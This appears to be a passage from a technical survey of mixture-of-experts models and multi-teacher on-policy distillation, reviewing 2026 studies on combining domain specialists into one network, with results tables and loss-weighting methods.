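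In one medical imaging study, specialists gained on some inputs and lost on others. Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging*, classified images from a collection of 1.35 million CT, magnetic resonance and ultrasound scans into 165 classes. A small router identified the scan type with more than 99.9% accuracy, so routing mistakes can explain very little of the result.

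With one specialist per scan type, the F1 score rose by 0.041 on CT scans of the lung but fell on all eight groups of MR scans, by as much as 0.087 for the brain. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Kaiser and colleagues then added a generalist trained on every type of scan. For each image, the system runs the generalist and one specialist, and a classifier for that scan type uses the features from both.

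A single network with 35.0 million weights had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.756, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. The specialists alone scored 0.764, and the generalist with specialists scored 0.770. This last system also had 35.0 million weights but used only 16.4 million of them on each image.

Most of the benefit of sharing came from starting the specialists as copies of the generalist. They scored 0.764 with that start and 0.639 without it. Running the generalist alongside them raised the score only to 0.765. A training penalty that pushes the generalist's and specialist's features apart added the remaining 0.005.

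Kaiser and colleagues' claim that only the combined system could detect six rare conditions, with F1 scores of up to 0.60, is weaker than it looks. Three of the six have 4, 5 and 8 test images. For two of those three, they report elsewhere that a single network had F1 scores of 0.400 and 0.316, which contradicts their claim that every other model scored zero. The combined system also scored 0.11 below the best alternative on normal abdominal CT scans, a class with 6,689 test images.

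### How specialists teach one student

Cortes and colleagues point out that a developer can train one network to imitate a whole gated system. That network needs fewer computing resources to run, but the developer has to retrain it whenever an expert changes. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation also combines specialists into one network, but without building the gated system first.

The developer starts with one general model and makes several copies. Reinforcement learning turns each copy into a specialist for one domain, and another copy becomes the student. "On-policy" means that the student writes the answers it learns from. The specialist for the prompt's domain then scores each token of the answer with

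A = ln(specialist's probability of the token) − ln(student's probability of the token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, A is ln(0.6/0.2), or +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, A is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The average of −A over tokens the student samples is the KL divergence from the student to the specialist, so the student reaches its target when the two distributions match.

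Every token gets its own score here, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole answer. The student is also scored on text it produces itself, including its mistakes, rather than trained on answers the specialist has written.

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ma and colleagues (2026) and Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) for the method, and lists DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA among the developers that have since used it in frontier models. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large systems score only the token the student chose, while DeepSeek-V4 compares the student's and teacher's distributions over the whole vocabulary.

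### One pipeline in detail

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion weights, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. After pretraining, its developers proceeded in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model on general examples. The result was the starting point for every teacher and for the student.
2. They trained six teachers by reinforcement learning, covering tool use, professional documents, long texts, mathematics, code and science, and chat. A seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful solutions to programming tasks.
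3. At each distillation step, the student wrote one answer to each of 512 prompts. The teacher for each prompt's domain returned the log-probability of every token in the answer.
4. They updated the student with these scores alone, without any task rewards. They skipped tokens whose probability differed too much between the copy of the student that wrote the answer and the copy in training.

The developers grouped the 13 domains of reinforcement learning tasks into six training runs. They avoided training one model on all 13 because the domains differ greatly in how long an answer takes to check and how much the rewards vary. They argue that mixing the domains would also tie together unrelated failures.

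Motif 3 is itself a mixture-of-experts model, with 384 routed experts in most layers. Its developers froze the routers while training the teachers and the student, so all these models kept the routers from the general stage. Separate training runs, rather than the experts inside the network, kept the domains apart. The main results compare the student with other companies' models rather than with its seven teachers, so they don't show how much of each teacher's skill the student retained.

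Limited hardware is another reason to combine specialists into one network. The Korean internet company NAVER built the medical model KMed-31B for institutions that can't send patient data outside (NAVER, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a model with 31 billion weights takes about 62 gigabytes of memory, and four separate specialists of that size would take about 248.

The medical tasks had also interfered with one another. When NAVER fine-tuned its base model on consultations, the model got better at open-ended health conversations but less accurate on two tests of medical knowledge and diagnosis. NAVER then trained four specialists, one each for open questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis and consultations, and distilled them into one student. Without extended reasoning, the student scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, up from 22.95. Its accuracy did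 not fall on any of four multiple-choice tests.

### Can the student overtake its teachers?

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Park, Bae and colleagues trained four 4-billion-weight specialists on two kinds of logic puzzle, text manipulation and a number game. They then used the specialists to teach an 8-billion-weight student. With plain distillation, the student's performance improved quickly and then levelled off near the specialists' average.

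Their own variant does better by also using task rewards. It takes the direction d in which reinforcement learning changed the specialist's token scores, and adds to the student's own gradient g half of its component along d:

new gradient = g + 0.5 (d · g) d.

The specialist's behaviour is then no longer a target. It only strengthens a part of the update that the rewards already support.

Park and colleagues also trained a separate 8-billion-weight network on each task, which allows a comparison at equal size. The table gives the average score over five checkpoints during training. The four specialists averaged 44.65.

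| Training method | Four networks, one task each | One network, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 41.81 | 47.68 |
| Plain distillation | 42.83 | 43.10 |
| Rewards and distillation as separate goals | 44.38 | 47.47 |
| Park and colleagues' variant | 55.18 | 58.77 |

The variant scores 58.77, which is 11.09 above mixed training on rewards and 14.12 above the specialists. The student is twice the size of each specialist and also learns from rewards, so this result is weak evidence of whether four specialists can fit into a network the size of one.

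With every method, the joint network scored at least as well as the separate networks of the same size. It ran for twice as many updates, but each task filled only a quarter of each batch, so it got about half as much training on each task as the separate networks did. These four tasks seem to help one another, and separating them loses that benefit.

### When one domain's feedback dominates

Li, Jiang and colleagues got a worse result with students the same size as their teachers. At 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, they trained specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions. The student with three teachers did not beat the best student with a single teacher at any of these sizes. The table shows the scores at 4 billion weights.

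| Model | Maths | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.2 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| Each domain's specialist | 54.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| Student, plain distillation | 50.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 |
| Student, rescaled feedback | 54.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| Student, trained on the specialists' written answers | 55.6 | 52.3 | 59.7 |

Plain distillation made the student worse at mathematics than it had been before training. The instruction-following specialist's scores varied much more widely than the mathematics specialist's. With the three domains weighted equally, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training.

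Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply each domain's scores by the overall spread divided by that domain's spread, keeping the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. This raised the average at every size. Scaling down only the instruction-following scores produced most of the gain, and fixed multipliers of 2, 1 and 0.25 worked about as well at the two larger sizes. Much of the benefit came from suitable weights, as in the dispute over gradient surgery.

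Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite imbalance in *Open-MOPD*, using a 3-billion-weight student with the same three domains. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while those in mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. The two results differ because the losses were averaged differently. Gao and colleagues weighted every token equally, so long answers dominated. Li, Jiang and colleagues averaged within each answer first, which removed the effect of length, so the size of the feedback dominated.

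Gao and colleagues measured how much the student recovered of the specialists' advantage over the starting model. Plain distillation recovered 35.6%, less than the 49.3% from mixed reinforcement learning. Recovery rose to 83.4% when they gave each domain a third of the token weight, shifted weight towards domains where the student still differed most from its teacher, and recalculated the student's side of the scores before every update. Separate students, each taught only by one domain's specialist, recovered 88.0%, so joint training accounts for only 4.6 of the 16.6 percentage points still missing.

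The opposite weighting rule, which favours domains with small scores, made training collapse. As the network came closer to a domain's teacher, that domain's scores shrank, which raised its weight and shrank the scores further. Li, Jiang and colleagues' multiplier also favours domains with less varied scores, but its cap of 4 may have kept training stable.

### Merging the weights before distilling

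Specialists that share a starting model can also be combined without any training. A developer calculates how each specialist's weights differ from the starting model's, then adds the sum or average of those changes to the starting model. In studies by Gao and colleagues and by Li, Jiang and colleagues, adding the full changes gave a better model than plain multi-teacher distillation. If the specialists had mostly needed opposite changes to the same weights, the changes would largely have cancelled out.

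Chang and colleagues used such a merge as the student's starting point. They had five specialists in images and text, each a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights.

| Model | Average over five domains |
|---|---|
| Common starting model | 58.1 |
| One network trained on the pooled data | 65.9 |
| Average of the specialists' weights, no further training | 67.6 |
| The same after 50 distillation updates | 69.8 |
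| Best specialist in each domain | 70.9 |

After distillation, the single network scored within 1.9 points of the best specialist in four domains and 1.1 points above it in the fifth. The starting point mattered more than any later choice Chang and colleagues tested. From the common starting model, 50 updates reached a score of only 66.5. Merging may work less well elsewhere. In a study of text specialists that they cite, a simple average closed less than half of the gap to the teachers.

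### Interference that balancing doesn't remove

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends on which domains share the student. Mathematics and code combined well, but when medicine was paired with either one, the student's medical scores fell below those of a student taught medicine alone. The share of layers with conflicting gradients was also much higher in the medical pairings and grew later in training.

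The remedy has a second teacher score the same answer. For example, the mathematics specialist also scores the tokens of a medical answer. Training strengthens the medical specialist's feedback where both teachers' scores support the same kind of change, and weakens it where they conflict. The method also computes a gradient from each teacher's scores and uses projection to remove part of the conflict between the gradients, while keeping the medical gradient above a minimum length.

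Both gradients come from the same text, so different inputs can't distort the comparison. But the mathematics specialist's predictions on a medical answer are only an indirect guide to what would damage the student's mathematics. In high-conflict pairings, the method raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 percentage points over plain distillation. The student's size did not change, so at least that much of the lost accuracy came from how it was trained.

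### What a matching student shows about capacity

If a single student matches specialists of its own size in every domain, lack of capacity can't explain why joint training scored below those specialists. The students that Li, Jiang and colleagues trained on written answers come closest to doing this. At all three sizes, they scored above each domain's specialist or within 1.2 points of it. Their training recipe differed from the other students', so the result doesn't show that written answers are generally a better way to teach. It also doesn't show that capacity never matters, because longer training might have produced specialists that no single student of that size could match.

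The student also has few contradictions to resolve when it learns to match such specialists. A prompt usually shows whether it calls for a proof, a program or a medical diagnosis, which gives the student a cue even though it isn't given the label that selects its teacher. Gao and colleagues measured disagreement by having all three specialists score the same tokens in the same context. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than e (about 2.7) on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving out the tokens they disagreed on most during training made the student slightly worse.

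Teachers can still contradict each other. In Motif Technologies' pipeline, the teacher for long texts earned a third of the full reward for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. A teacher rewarded only for correct answers would learn to guess. If the same hard question came up in both domains, the two teachers would favour different responses.

Distillation would handle such a case worse than ordinary training does. In the counting example, suppose each specialist gives its own next token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other 99 tokens. After "41", with no cue, the student that minimises its average KL divergence to the two specialists has

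q(x) ∝ √(p_A(x) · p_B(x)).

This gives 42 and 40 a probability of 0.334 each and leaves 0.331 for the 98 tokens that neither specialist favours. Its loss on the actual data is 1.10 nats, compared with 0.693 for a network trained directly on both domains.
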